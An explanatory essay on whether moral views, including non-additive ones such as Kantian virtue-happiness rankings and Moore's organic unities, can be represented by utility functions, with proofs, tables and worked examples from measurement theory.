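# Non-additive moral values and moral values that no utility function can represent

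## What must be true of a moral view before a utility function can represent it?

A utility function assigns each outcome a real number. Economists use utility functions to describe what a person prefers, and moral philosophers can use them to describe which outcomes are better than others. In the moral case, the number measures moral value rather than anyone's happiness or self-interest, though happiness may well be one of the things that increase it.

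People doubt that a utility function can represent ethics for two different reasons. The first is that value may not be additive. In 1903, G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and he called a whole for which this fails an "organic unity". *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) gives the example of a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists. The second reason is that numbers may not be able to represent moral value at all, for example because one value takes absolute precedence over another or because some goods cannot be compared.

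The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that it is far from obvious that one can put numbers on value, but he thinks people reject additivity for a different reason. They think the value of a combination does not follow from the values of its components. For example, he likes riding his bike and he likes listening to music, but he does not like doing both at once. A function that assigns a number to each whole outcome is compatible with this objection.

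### Outcomes and rankings

An outcome is a complete way things could turn out, including everything that matters morally. If it matters whether somebody broke a promise along the way, two histories that end in the same place are different outcomes when only one of them includes a broken promise.

A ranking specifies, for any outcomes A and B, whether A is at least as good as B. A is better than B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. They are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. The ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

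Brown borrows a Kantian example from the philosopher Graham Oddie. On this view, it is better that a virtuous person is happy than unhappy, and better that a vicious person is unhappy than happy. Virtue and happiness, each present or absent, give four outcomes and so six pairs to compare, but these two claims settle only two of the pairs. To settle the rest, Brown supposes this order, from best to worst: virtuous and happy, virtuous and unhappy, vicious and unhappy, vicious and happy. A different Kantian might swap the middle two, on the ground that unhappiness is better when it fits the person's character. Both orders satisfy completeness, which requires only that a view rank every pair of outcomes.

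Transitivity is a stronger condition than it looks, because it applies to "equally good" as well as to "better". Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, imagines someone who thinks $1,000 is about the right sum for a project. She prefers $955 to $950, since it is closer, but has no sure preference between either of these and $1,080. If "no sure preference" means "equally good", her view violates transitivity. $950 is as good as $1,080, and $1,080 is as good as $955, so $950 should be as good as $955, but she prefers $955.

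### What it is to represent a ranking

A utility function represents a ranking when it gives one outcome a higher number than another exactly when the first is better, and equal numbers exactly when the two are equally good. The economist Ariel Rubinstein points out in his lecture notes on utility that the relation "greater than or equal to" among real numbers is complete and transitive. Any ranking that has a utility function must therefore be complete and transitive too. No utility function can represent the project funder's ranking, because it would have to give $955 both the same number as $950 and a higher one.

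The definition requires nothing else. The function assigns a number to each whole outcome, so nobody has to divide the outcome into parts, value them separately and add the values. For example, the function v = 2g + gh represents the Kantian order, where g is +1 for virtue and −1 for vice, and h is +1 for happiness and −1 for unhappiness.

| Outcome | g | h | 2g | gh | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
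| Virtuous and happy | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 3 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | +1 | −1 | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| Vicious and unhappy | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Vicious and happy | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The numbers 3, 1, −1 and −3 (which Brown also uses) are in the right order, so v represents the ranking. The term gh is an interaction, a contribution to value that depends on two features together. It is positive when happiness matches character and negative when it does not. The weight of 2 on g keeps both virtuous outcomes above both vicious ones, as would any weight above 1. At exactly 1 the middle two outcomes tie. With a weight between 0 and 1 they swap places, which gives the other Kantian's ranking, so that ranking has a utility function too.

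### Placing outcomes one at a time

We can show that a ranking has a utility function without finding a formula such as 2g + gh. Every complete and transitive ranking has one if there are finitely many outcomes, or countably many (meaning that they can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on, perhaps without end).

Rubinstein's proof for finitely many outcomes is very simple. Some outcome is worst, or several tie for worst. He assigns these the number 1, assigns 2 to the worst of the remaining outcomes, and continues until every outcome has a number. The Kantian outcomes get 4, 3, 2 and 1.

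An infinite list may contain no worst outcome, so this procedure may be unable to start. Rubinstein instead takes the outcomes in the order listed and gives each one a number that matches its rank among those already numbered, keeping all the numbers between −1 and 1.

1. Give the first outcome on the list the number 0.
2. Take the next outcome. If it is exactly as good as an earlier one, give it the same number.
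3. If not, divide the earlier outcomes into those that are worse than the newcomer and those that are better. Give the newcomer a number above all the numbers of the worse ones and below all the numbers of the better ones. If no earlier outcome is worse, −1 serves as the floor; if none is better, 1 serves as the ceiling.
4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the list runs: virtuous and unhappy, vicious and unhappy, virtuous and happy, vicious and happy. The first gets 0. Vicious and unhappy is worse, so it gets a number between −1 and 0, say −1/2. Virtuous and happy is better than both, so it gets a number between 0 and 1, say 1/2. Vicious and happy is worse than all three, so it gets a number between −1 and −1/2, say −3/4. From best to worst, the numbers are 1/2, 0, −1/2 and −3/4, so the better case always has the higher number.

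Step 3 can always be carried out. By completeness, every earlier outcome is either better or worse than the new one. By transitivity, each of the worse outcomes is worse than each of the better ones, so it already has a lower number. Since only finitely many outcomes have numbers at any stage, there is a real number between the highest number among the worse outcomes and the lowest among the better ones. The finished function represents the whole ranking because any two outcomes are both on the list. Once the later of the two has been given its number, their numbers are in the right order, and no later step changes them.

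Fishburn proves a slightly more general version, in which only the levels of value need to be countable. There can be uncountably many outcomes, as long as they fall into countably many groups of equally good ones. This matters for the Kantian example because a virtuous person can be happy in endlessly many ways. If the differences among those ways have no moral importance, the example still has only four levels.

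The proof doesn't depend on what the moral view is about or why it ranks outcomes as it does. The value of happiness may depend on virtue, and the value of virtue on something else. A utility function can represent the resulting ranking as long as it is complete and transitive and has countably many levels of value.

### The countability condition

In his lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean gives a short version of the same proof and then asks his students why it does not work for uncountable sets. It fails because the procedure works through a list, and even an endless list leaves out some members of an uncountable set. The proof therefore does not cover a view on which happiness can take any real value between two limits and more of it is always better, since that view has uncountably many levels of value.

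A complete and transitive ranking often has a utility function. In Fishburn's statement of the general condition, there must be a countable set of outcomes such that whenever one outcome is better than another, some member of the set is no better than the first and no worse than the second. We can call this the countability condition. A complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if it meets this condition. For example, if outcomes are ranked by happiness and happiness comes in every real degree, the outcomes whose degree of happiness is a fraction form such a set, because there are only countably many fractions and there is one between any two real numbers.

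The words "end points included" matter because in the Kantian order no outcome ranks strictly between "virtuous and happy" and "virtuous and unhappy". If the condition required a member strictly between them, it would rule out this order, even though the numbers 3, 1, −1, −3 represent it. Because end points count, the four outcomes themselves can serve as the required set, and any countable collection of outcomes meets the condition in the same way.

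We can prove that the condition is sufficient by listing the members of the countable set as d1, d2, d3 and so on, and giving them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each outcome gets a total, in which a member's weight counts once if the outcome is exactly as good as that member, twice if it is better, and not at all if it is worse. No total exceeds 2, and each member adds at least as much to a better outcome's total as to a worse one's. If y is better than x, the condition guarantees a member d that is at least as good as x and no better than y. If d is better than x, its weight counts at least once toward y's total and not at all toward x's. If d is exactly as good as x, its weight counts twice toward y's total and once toward x's. Either way y has the higher total, so the totals represent the ranking.

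For the other direction, suppose some function represents the ranking. For each pair of fractions, pick one outcome whose number lies between them, if there is one. This gives a countable set, but it may miss both levels of a neighbouring pair, meaning two levels with no outcome ranked between them. Each such pair has an empty interval between its two numbers. These intervals do not overlap and each contains a fraction, so there are only countably many. Add one outcome from the lower level of each pair, and the set is still countable and satisfies the condition.

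Some complete and transitive rankings fail the condition. Fishburn's examples are lexicographic orders, which rank options by one value and use a second value only to break ties.

Economists usually assume that the ranking is continuous: if A is better than B, then small enough changes to either do not reverse the order. Rubinstein proves that on ordinary spaces of quantities continuity guarantees a utility function. But Fishburn's later survey, *Ordinal measurement*, describes this sort of assumption as sufficient and not necessary. Suppose, for example, that virtue and happiness each range from −1 to 1, and that a person's happiness, h, counts fully in her favour when her virtue is zero or above and fully against her when it is below zero. The value of the outcome is then h in the first case and −h in the second. If her happiness is 1, the slightest fall in virtue from zero takes the value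 from 1 to −1. The ranking is therefore not continuous, but this rule is still a utility function for it. So sharp thresholds alone do not prevent a utility function from representing a moral view.

### How much the numbers mean

When a function is built by fitting each outcome in among the earlier ones, the choice of numbers is largely arbitrary, because any others in the same order would have worked as well. Rubinstein states the general result that if a function represents a ranking, so does any strictly increasing rescaling of it. So 3, 1, −1, −3 and 4, 3, 2, 1 represent the Kantian order equally well, as do the cubes 27, 1, −1, −27. A scale on which only the order has meaning is called ordinal. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) note in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that preferences, on the standard definition, likewise carry information about ranking but not intensity.

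On a cardinal scale the sizes of the differences also have meaning, and one may change only the zero and the unit. Constructing such a scale requires more than a ranking of outcomes. *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023), for instance, starts from two orderings, one of the alternatives and one of the differences between them. Ratios still have no meaning on a cardinal scale, because they require a ratio scale, which has a fixed zero. In Brown's table, for example, the four Kantian outcomes start with the values 6, 4, 2 and 0, and he subtracts the average to get 3, 1, −1 and −3. The differences stay the same, but the best outcome goes from one and a half times as good as the next to three times as good.

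These distinctions matter when somebody has to act without knowing the facts. Brown considers whether to give a benefit to a person who may or may not be virtuous. Giving is better if it has a higher expected value than withholding, which depends on the probability p that she is virtuous. If the four outcomes have the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, giving is better when p is above 1/2. Raising the top value from 3 to 10 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged, but giving is then better whenever p is above 2/11. Someone who holds only the Kantian order has no reason to use one set of numbers rather than the other.

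### Four demands

A claim that a utility function can or cannot capture ethics may be about any of four requirements.

The weakest demand is that some function exists which represents the ranking. For the Kantian order one does.

A stronger condition is that the function be separable, which requires that the ranking of two outcomes never depend on the respects in which they are alike. The Kantian view violates this condition. If two outcomes differ only in how happy a person is, then on the Kantian view the happier outcome is better if she is virtuous in both and worse if she is vicious in both.

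Additivity is the demand that the value of an outcome be the sum of numbers assigned to its respects, here a(g) for virtue and b(h) for happiness. A sum of this kind is always separable, because whatever two outcomes share contributes the same amount to each and cancels. (Going from separability back to a sum takes further conditions.) So the Kantian view must fail additivity as well, and one can check it directly. Since virtuous and happy is better than virtuous and unhappy,

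a(+1) + b(+1) > a(+1) + b(−1), and so b(+1) > b(−1).

Since vicious and unhappy is better than vicious and happy,

a(−1) + b(−1) > a(−1) + b(+1), and so b(−1) > b(+1).

No numbers satisfy both. The argument uses only the order of the outcomes, so rescaling the numbers does not help. It also uses only the two comparisons that make up Kant's view, so it does not matter how one fills in the other four.

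Whether a moral view is additive depends on what counts as a part. Brown shows that if the parts are propositions, and no overlap is counted twice, additivity puts no constraint on the values of whole outcomes. In the Kantian case his smallest parts are the denials of the four outcomes, such as "she is not both virtuous and happy". Each outcome entails the denials of the other three. If the four denials have the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, in the order of the table, the outcome in which she is virtuous and happy gets −1 + 1 + 3 = 3, which is the correct value, and the other three outcomes also get their correct values. Brown does not claim that this vindicates additivity in any interesting sense. None of these denials can be true without one of the full outcomes being true, and he thinks their values have no practical importance. Still, additivity always fails relative to some division into parts,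 and most people have in mind the natural division between virtue and happiness.

The remaining requirement concerns risk. A utility function has the expectational form when ranking risky prospects by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities gives the correct order. This requirement is independent of additivity. In the calculation about the uncertain benefit, we could average the values of v even though v contains an interaction. Conversely, someone could hold that the value of each outcome is a plain sum and still refuse to rank gambles by their averages, perhaps out of caution about the worst case.

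A moral view can therefore fail separability, additivity or the expectational form and still have a utility function. To show that a view has no utility function, a critic must find two outcomes it leaves unranked, a breach of transitivity, or a violation of the countability condition. The dependence of happiness on virtue involves none of these.

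## When is the value of an outcome the sum of separate contributions?

On the Kantian view, a person's virtue determines whether her happiness makes the outcome better or worse. Many other moral views hold that more happiness is always better, more knowledge is always better, and so on for each respect that matters. Even on these views, the value of an outcome need not be a sum of separate contributions, one from each respect.

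### Weak and strong separability

A ranking is weakly separable if the order of two outcomes that differ in only one respect never depends on the other respects. It is strongly separable if the order of two outcomes never depends on the respects in which they are alike, however many respects they differ in. So far we have called this stronger condition separability.

*Separability*, a chapter of lecture notes, illustrates the difference with a person looking for a flat who cares only about size, location and rent. If the rent is £500 a month, she prefers 50 m² in the centre to 40 m² at the beach, but if it is £400, she prefers the 40 m² at the beach. We can complete the example by giving each of the eight possible flats a number, with higher numbers for better flats.

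| Flat | £500 | £400 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m², central | 0 | 4 |
| 40 m², beach | 1 | 6 |
| 50 m², central | 2 | 5 |
| 50 m², beach | 3 | 7 |

If two flats differ only in size, the larger has the higher number; if only in location, the beach flat does; and if only in rent, the cheaper one does. So the ranking is weakly separable. But the larger central flat has a higher number than the smaller beach flat when both cost £500 (2 against 1), and a lower one when both cost £400 (5 against 6). The ranking is therefore not strongly separable, so no sum of separate contributions from size, location and rent represents it.

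According to the chapter, if someone has a basic desire for happiness, we would expect more happiness to be better by her lights whenever everything else she cares about stays the same. This is a reason to expect weak separability, but not to think that if trading some happiness for knowledge is better at one level of health, it must be better at every level. The chapter's own example of wine suggests that even weak separability is open to doubt. Someone may want a glass now and then but not every day, so whether wine today is an improvement depends on whether she had some yesterday.

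### Debreu's theorem

We already know that every additive ranking is strongly separable. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a converse in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a paper that also appears in his 1983 collection *Mathematical Economics*. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a slightly more general version, which makes three assumptions:

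- At least three respects matter. A respect matters if changing it alone makes at least one outcome better or worse.
- The levels of each respect form an unbroken range, such as all the real numbers between two limits. (The technical term is a connected space.)
- The ranking is continuous, so that small enough changes never reverse a strict preference.

Under these assumptions, a ranking has an additive representation

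V(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

if and only if it is complete, transitive and strongly separable. Each function on the right depends on the level of one respect and can have any continuous shape. Additivity therefore does not require that every unit of happiness count equally. The hundredth unit may add much less than the first, as long as what it adds does not depend on anything else. Nor do all respects have to be equally important, since the functions already include the weights.

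### Why two respects need a different condition

With only two respects, strong separability is no stronger than weak separability, because two outcomes that differ in both respects have nothing in common and the condition does not apply to them. Fishburn shows by example that the condition is then too weak to guarantee that value is a sum of separate contributions. Let one respect, x, have levels 1, 2 and 3, let the other, y, have levels 1, 3 and 5, and let the value of an outcome be xy + xʸ.

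| | y = 1 | y = 3 | y = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| x = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so more of either respect is always better and the ranking is separable. Now suppose that a sum a(x) + b(y) represented it. The outcomes (2, 1) and (1, 3) tie at 4, and the outcomes (1, 5) and (3, 1) tie at 6. Hence

a(2) + b(1) = a(1) + b(3),

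a(1) + b(5) = a(3) + b(1).

Adding these equations cancels a(1) and b(1), leaving a(2) + b(5) = a(3) + b(3). So (2, 5) and (3, 3) should also tie, but their values are 42 and 36.

The condition that this ranking violates is double cancellation. For any levels A₁, A₂, A₃ of one respect and B₁, B₂, B₃ of the other:

if (A₁, B₁) is at least as good as (A₂, B₂), and (A₂, B₃) is at least as good as (A₃, B₁), then (A₁, B₃) is at least as good as (A₃, B₂).

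A sum satisfies this condition because A₂ and B₁ appear on both sides and cancel. (The chapter *Separability* has A₂ in place of A₁ in the conclusion, which must be a misprint, because some additive rankings violate the condition in that form.) The standard measurement literature often uses the version with "equally good" throughout, which Luce and Suppes call the Thomsen condition in *Representational Measurement Theory*. Wakker proves that when exactly two respects matter and the ranking is continuous on unbroken ranges, the ranking is additive if and only if it is complete, transitive and separable and satisfies the Thomsen condition.

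The problem can also be shown on a graph, with the two respects on the axes and curves joining equally good outcomes. The ranking is additive if stretching and squeezing the two axes can turn all these curves into parallel straight lines. Luce and Suppes observe that if separability were enough for additivity, one could do this to any set of curves that do not cross. Debreu bases his proof on a theorem about when three families of curves can be turned into three families of parallel lines. Here the families are the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the curves of equal value.

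### What a third respect adds

When a third respect matters, strong separability implies the Thomsen condition. Suppose that, with the third respect at level C, (A₁, B₁) ties with (A₂, B₂), and (A₂, B₃) ties with (A₃, B₁). We can then find a level D of the third respect such that B₂ with D is exactly as good as B₁ with C.

1. By the choice of D, (A₁, B₂, D) is as good as (A₁, B₁, C), which ties with (A₂, B₂, C).
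2. So (A₁, B₂, D) and (A₂, B₂, C) are equally good. They share B₂. By strong separability they remain equally good if we put B₃ in its place, so (A₁, B₃, D) is as good as (A₂, B₃, C).
3. (A₂, B₃, C) ties with (A₃, B₁, C), which by the choice of D is as good as (A₃, B₂, D).
4. So (A₁, B₃, D) is as good as (A₃, B₂, D). They share D, and therefore (A₁, B₃) ties with (A₃, B₂) whatever the level of the third respect.

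The argument requires a suitable D. The technical conditions guarantee that one exists, at least when B₁ and B₂ are close in value, and a full proof handles larger differences by breaking them into small steps.

Without such a D, a ranking can be strongly separable in three respects and still not be additive. For example, we can add to Fishburn's table a third respect, z, which is either 0 or 1, and let the value be xy + xʸ + 1000z. If two outcomes share z, the table gives their order, whether z is 0 or 1. If they share x, the one with the higher z is better, and if z is the same too, the one with the higher y. The same holds with x and y exchanged. The order of two outcomes therefore never depends on what they share, so the ranking is strongly separable. But the outcomes with z = 0 form the original table, which no sum represents. There are only eighteen outcomes here, so a further condition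 is needed even in some finite cases, although *Separability* mentions a further technical condition only for uncountably many combinations.

For finitely many outcomes, Fishburn gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a ranking to be additive. Suppose two lists of outcomes have the same length, and in each respect the levels on one list are a reordering of the levels on the other. A ranking is additive if and only if there is no such pair in which every outcome on one list is at least as good as its counterpart on the other and at least one is better. The condition is necessary because, in a sum, the two lists have the same total. Double cancellation deals with certain lists of three, but Fishburn notes, following Scott and Suppes, that no fixed length is enough for every finite set. He advises trying to construct a violation. Failure to find one is some evidence for additivity, though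 hardly a proof.

### Unit and zero

Under Debreu's conditions, the additive function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero. If V is one additive representation, the others are exactly the functions αV + t, where α is a positive number and t is any number. Each respect can have its own zero, because adding a constant to one contribution changes the value of every outcome by the same amount. But all respects must share a unit. Suppose a change raises the contribution of happiness by 3 and lowers the contribution of knowledge by 2. The change is an improvement, but if we doubled the numbers for knowledge alone, the loss would be 4 and the change would count as a worsening.

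So a ranking of outcomes can yield a cardinal scale. One can take any small step in one respect as the unit and measure the other respects by finding the steps that exactly compensate for it. This method requires many levels. Suppose virtue (g) and happiness (h) have only two levels each, +1 and −1. The sums 2g + h and 5g + h then rank the four outcomes in the same order, but the first gives them the values 3, 1, −1 and −3 and the second gives them 6, 4, −4 and −6, and no change of unit and zero turns one set of values into the other.

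*Separability* suggests using this uniqueness to answer those who think that utilities are arbitrary apart from their order. The answer works only if there is some reason to favour the additive function over others that represent the same ranking, such as the cube of V, which is not in general a sum. As Fishburn stresses, a ranking counts as additive when at least one function that represents it is a sum.

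### Adding by joining

Length is additive in a different way. We compare two rods by laying them side by side, and join them by placing them end to end. If a∘b is rods a and b joined together, then, as Luce and Suppes explain, additive measurement requires a function f such that f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b), and f(a) is at least as great as f(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b. For value, a and b might be a friendship and a discovery, and a∘b the whole that contains both. Each part then has a value by itself. Respects such as happiness and virtue are different, since nobody can be happy to some degree without also having some degree of virtue or vice.

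Such a function exists only if joining behaves properly. The order in which one joins things and the way one groups them must make no difference, for example, and enough copies of a short rod must exceed any longer one. The important condition for ethics is monotonicity: a is better than b just in case a with c is better than b with c. (Most alleged organic unities are wholes that seem to break it.)

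Suppose monotonicity fails, so that a is better than b, but b∘c is better than a∘c. If f represents the ranking and adds over joining, then

f(a) > f(b), because a is better than b, and

f(b) + f(c) > f(a) + f(c), because b∘c is better than a∘c.

Subtracting f(c) from both sides of the second line gives f(b) > f(a), which contradicts the first. The argument applies to any f, so no choice of scale avoids the contradiction. A non-additive utility function is still possible. For example, if the order from best to worst is b∘c, a∘c, a, b, the numbers 4, 3, 2, 1 represent it.

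Joining also fixes the zero. If we add 5 to every value of f, the value of a∘b rises by 5 but the sum of the values of a and b rises by 10, so the equation fails. We can choose only the unit, so f is a ratio scale. A ratio scale does not require additivity. Luce and Suppes report a 1979 result by Cohen and Narens that if we drop only the requirement that grouping make no difference, a numerical representation still exists and is still unique up to the unit.

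### The scale and the respects

Some rankings look non-additive only because of the scale. Suppose the value of a life is its length in years, x, multiplied by its quality, y, where both are positive. At quality 2, going from ten years to twenty raises the value from 20 to 40. At quality 6 it raises the value from 60 to 120, three times as much. That is an interaction, since what the extra years contribute depends on the quality. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

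log(xy) = log x + log y.

On this scale (with logarithms to base 10), the ten extra years add about 0.3 at either quality. Since the logarithm is strictly increasing, every life keeps its place in the ranking. Similarly, mass is volume times density, so the logarithm of mass is the sum of the logarithms of volume and density.

Whether the values of joined things add up also depends on the scale. Luce and Suppes discuss the formula U(a∘b) = U(a) + U(b) − δU(a)U(b), where a∘b is a and b together and δ is a constant. With δ = 0.1, two goods worth 5 each are together worth only 7.5. If we replace every value U by −ln(1 − 0.1U), each good is worth about 0.69 and the pair about 1.39, which is exactly the sum before rounding. So a whole being worth less than the sum of its parts on some scale does not show that the ranking is non-additive. One would need a reason to think that the scale is the right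 one. Such a reason might come from risk, since averages of U and averages of the new values can rank gambles differently.

No strictly increasing transformation can remove an interaction that reverses the order. If the quality of a life can fall below zero, the product xy of quality and length makes a longer life better at quality 2 and worse at quality −2. The ranking is then not even weakly separable, as it would have to be for the value to be a sum. The Kantian interaction between virtue and happiness also reverses the order.

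Choosing different respects can remove even that interaction. We can keep virtue, g, but replace happiness, h, with the fit between happiness and character, m, which is +1 when a virtuous person is happy or a vicious person is unhappy, and −1 otherwise. The Kantian function 2g + gh then becomes 2g + m, which is a plain sum. The chapter *Separability* proposes a similar general principle for preferences, that if they are not separable in the respects we have listed, we have not listed everything the person basically cares about.

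Brown's denials also gave a sum, but he thought the values of those denials had no practical importance. Virtue and fit are more natural respects than the denials, and a Kantian may well think that fit is what matters. But happiness still doesn't make a fixed contribution of its own, and the believer in additivity presumably wanted one.

Once the respects are settled, additivity rules out nearly all rankings of outcomes. Three yes-or-no respects give eight outcomes, which can be ranked without ties in 40,320 ways. Each ranking has a utility function, but only 384 are weakly separable. An additive ranking is determined by which answer is better in each respect (8 possibilities), the order of importance of the respects (6), and whether the most important respect outweighs the other two together (2). So 96 rankings, or one in 420, are additive.

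## Do organic unities put value beyond a utility function?

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore observes that the value of some wholes "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". By value he means intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself rather than through its effects. He thinks it certain that two good things can form a whole worth immensely more than the sum of their values, and that two bad things can form a whole much worse than the sum of their badness. It also seems to him that a whole made only of indifferent things can have great value.

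His own example is the consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it. He argues that consciousness also has little value by itself, because we are conscious whenever we are aware of anything, and many such states are worth very little even when their objects are neutral. So the two values add up to less than the great value of being conscious of something beautiful.

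Moore defines an organic whole as one whose value is "different in amount" from the sum of the values of its parts, so the whole must have an amount of value. Anyone who applies this definition therefore already accepts that each whole outcome has a number for its value, which is what a utility function needs. We can check this by writing a utility function for each standard case.

### Crime and punishment

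In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the book, Moore considers a whole made up of two evils, a person's wickedness and the pain of his punishment. He distinguishes the value of this whole "as a whole", which arises only from the combination, from its value "on the whole", which is the total:

value on the whole = value as a whole + sum of the values of the parts.

Suppose the wickedness is worth −10 and the pain −4, so their sum is −14. Moore considers the possibility that the two evils together are less bad than either alone. The total must then be above −4, so the combination must contribute more than 10. He sees no reason to think that such a whole is ever positively good, so the contribution must be less than 14. We can take it to be 11.

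| | No pain | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| No crime | 0 | −4 |
| Crime | −10 | −3 |

If w is 1 when there is a crime and 0 otherwise, and p is 1 when there is pain and 0 otherwise, the value is −10w − 4p + 11wp. Pain makes things worse when there is no crime and better when there is one. The ranking is therefore not even weakly separable, and no change of scale can make it a sum of separate contributions from crime and pain. But the formula is still a utility function, and it implies Moore's practical conclusion that once a crime has occurred, it may be worth creating a second evil, apart from deterrence or any other consequence.

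Many people do not believe that the suffering of criminals improves the world, so the philosopher Sven Danielsson devised a version of the case that does not rely on that belief. Carlson (2016) discusses it in a Swedish article on organic wholes. In one outcome, Alf commits a crime and goes to prison. In the other, Beth commits an equally bad crime and Alf goes to prison. The parts have the same values in both outcomes, but the second outcome is worse because Alf is innocent.

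We can keep the values −10 and −4 and add a bonus k when the person in prison is the one who committed the crime. A retributivist might set k at 11, as before, which makes the outcomes worth −3 with the bonus and −14 without it. Someone who thinks prison never makes things better might set k at 2. Imprisoning Alf for his own crime is then worth −12, which is worse than leaving him free (−10) but better than imprisoning him for Beth's (−14). Danielsson's comparison is more convincing than Moore's because it requires only that k be positive, while Moore's requires k to be above 10.

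### Two paintings and a piece of music

Roderick Chisholm's case involves only good things. Let a and c be the contemplation of two exactly similar beautiful paintings, and b the contemplation of a beautiful piece of music. Taken alone, a is slightly better than b. But Chisholm thinks that combining different goods is better, other things being equal, than combining similar ones, so b with c is better than a with c.

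Let p be the number of paintings contemplated and m the number of pieces of music. Let d be +1 if the person contemplates two things of different kinds, −1 if she contemplates two of the same kind, and 0 if she contemplates only one thing. The function 5p + 4m + d then gives these values:

| Contemplated | Sum of parts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Music (b) | 4 | 4 |
| Painting (a, or c) | 5 | 5 |
| Two like paintings (a∘c) | 10 | 9 |
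| Painting and music (b∘c) | 9 | 10 |

Here a is better than b, but b∘c is better than a∘c. This violates monotonicity, which requires that adding the same thing to two others not change their order. No function that makes the value of a whole the sum of the values of its parts can therefore represent the ranking, but a non-additive function with the values 4, 5, 9 and 10 can.

Not everyone accepts that variety has value in itself. Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) reports the reply that variety is good because it prevents boredom, and that this may be enough to explain our intuition. There is a similar dispute about lives that improve over time. Some philosophers hold that a life with days worth 1, 2 and 3 is better than one with days worth 3, 2 and 1, but critics suspect that we are only noticing the good effects of an upward trend. If the critics are right, there is no organic unity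 in these cases. Otherwise, we need a function with an extra term, such as half a point for each rise from one day to the next, which makes the first life worth 7 and the second 6.

### What is the whole being compared with?

Moore's definition is odd because it seems to rely on a sum that we have no right to talk about. To say that b∘c is worth one more than the sum of the values of its parts, we need a scale on which adding values makes sense. We can't construct one by joining contemplations in the same person's life, because monotonicity fails.

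One solution is to construct the scale from a different way of joining things. Suppose that variety matters only within a life. If one person contemplates a painting and a stranger in another century contemplates a similar one, neither person's experience is repetitive, and the two experiences may be worth 5 + 5 = 10. If joining experiences across lives satisfies monotonicity and the other conditions for additive measurement, it gives us a ratio scale. We can then use that scale to measure experiences within one life, and find that contemplating two similar paintings is worth only 9 there. This makes sense of Moore's comparison between the value of a whole and the sum of the values of its parts.

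This also removes an apparent conflict in Carlson's work. In 2001 he argued that, contrary to received opinion, Moore's principle is compatible with the additive measurement of intrinsic value. (He saw a harder problem in goods that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh.) Later he treated an organic unity as a whole that involves a violation of monotonicity, which additive measurement requires. The two claims are consistent as long as we construct the scale with a different way of joining things from the one that produces the organic unity. If value had to add up over every way of joining things, a single organic unity would rule out additive measurement.

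We can also define organic unities without sums. Lemos (2010), in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, considers it a merit of Chisholm's approach that it avoids sums. Roughly, some of a part's badness is "defeated" if the part is worse than the whole and no separate good part accounts for the difference. In Moore's case, the crime alone is worth −10, the crime with punishment is worth −3, and the only other part, the punishment, is bad, so some of the crime's badness is defeated. To establish this, we only need to know which things are good, which are bad, and which are better than which.

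### Do parts keep their value?

Moore holds that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. If it has no value by itself, it has none as part of a valuable whole, even if it is necessary to that whole. He thinks that inferring the value of the part from the value of the whole is a mistake, like inferring that each stone is two because there are two stones.

Other philosophers think that the parts change in value. *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (Hurka 1998) calls this the conditionality reading, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, and calls Moore's the holistic reading. On the conditionality reading, happiness might be good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, and there is no need for an additional value that belongs to the whole.

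*Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism* (Fletcher 2010) gives an example in which A takes pleasure in believing that B admires him. By itself, the pleasure is worth 5, B's admiration 5, B's indifference 0, and B's loathing −5. The last two columns of the table show how each reading can produce Fletcher's totals.

| B's real attitude | Sum of fixed values | Total | Moore: added by the whole | Conditional: value of the pleasure |
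|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 10 | 20 | +10 | 15 |
| Indifference | 5 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Loathing | 0 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

In the last row, for instance, Moore's follower says the parts are still worth 5 and −5 but form a very bad whole. A defender of the conditional reading can say that pleasure in the imagined admiration of someone who loathes you is worth −5. Adding the −5 for the loathing gives −10.

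Hurka shows that the two readings can always yield the same conclusions about overall value. Given Moore's numbers, we can distribute the amount the whole adds among its parts to get the values the parts have in that whole. We can also start from the conditional numbers, add up the changes in the parts' values, and attribute the total to the whole. So the choice between the readings makes no difference to the utility function for whole outcomes. But there are usually many ways to distribute the amount. In the last row, for example, we could equally have left the pleasure at 5 and lowered the loathing to −15.

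Hurka also thinks that some evaluative views are more naturally expressed in one way and some in the other, and one of his examples is malicious pleasure. Suppose a victim's suffering is worth −10 and a spectator's enjoyment of it would ordinarily be worth 3. Simple addition gives −7, which implies that the enjoyment makes things better, and that is hard to believe. Heathwood explains that Moore could not reply that this enjoyment is bad because of its object. Moore thought that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties, and the pleasure might be intrinsically the same as pleasure in someone's good fortune, so he had to attribute the badness to the whole. On the conditional reading, we can say more directly that there is nothing good about enjoying another person's pain.

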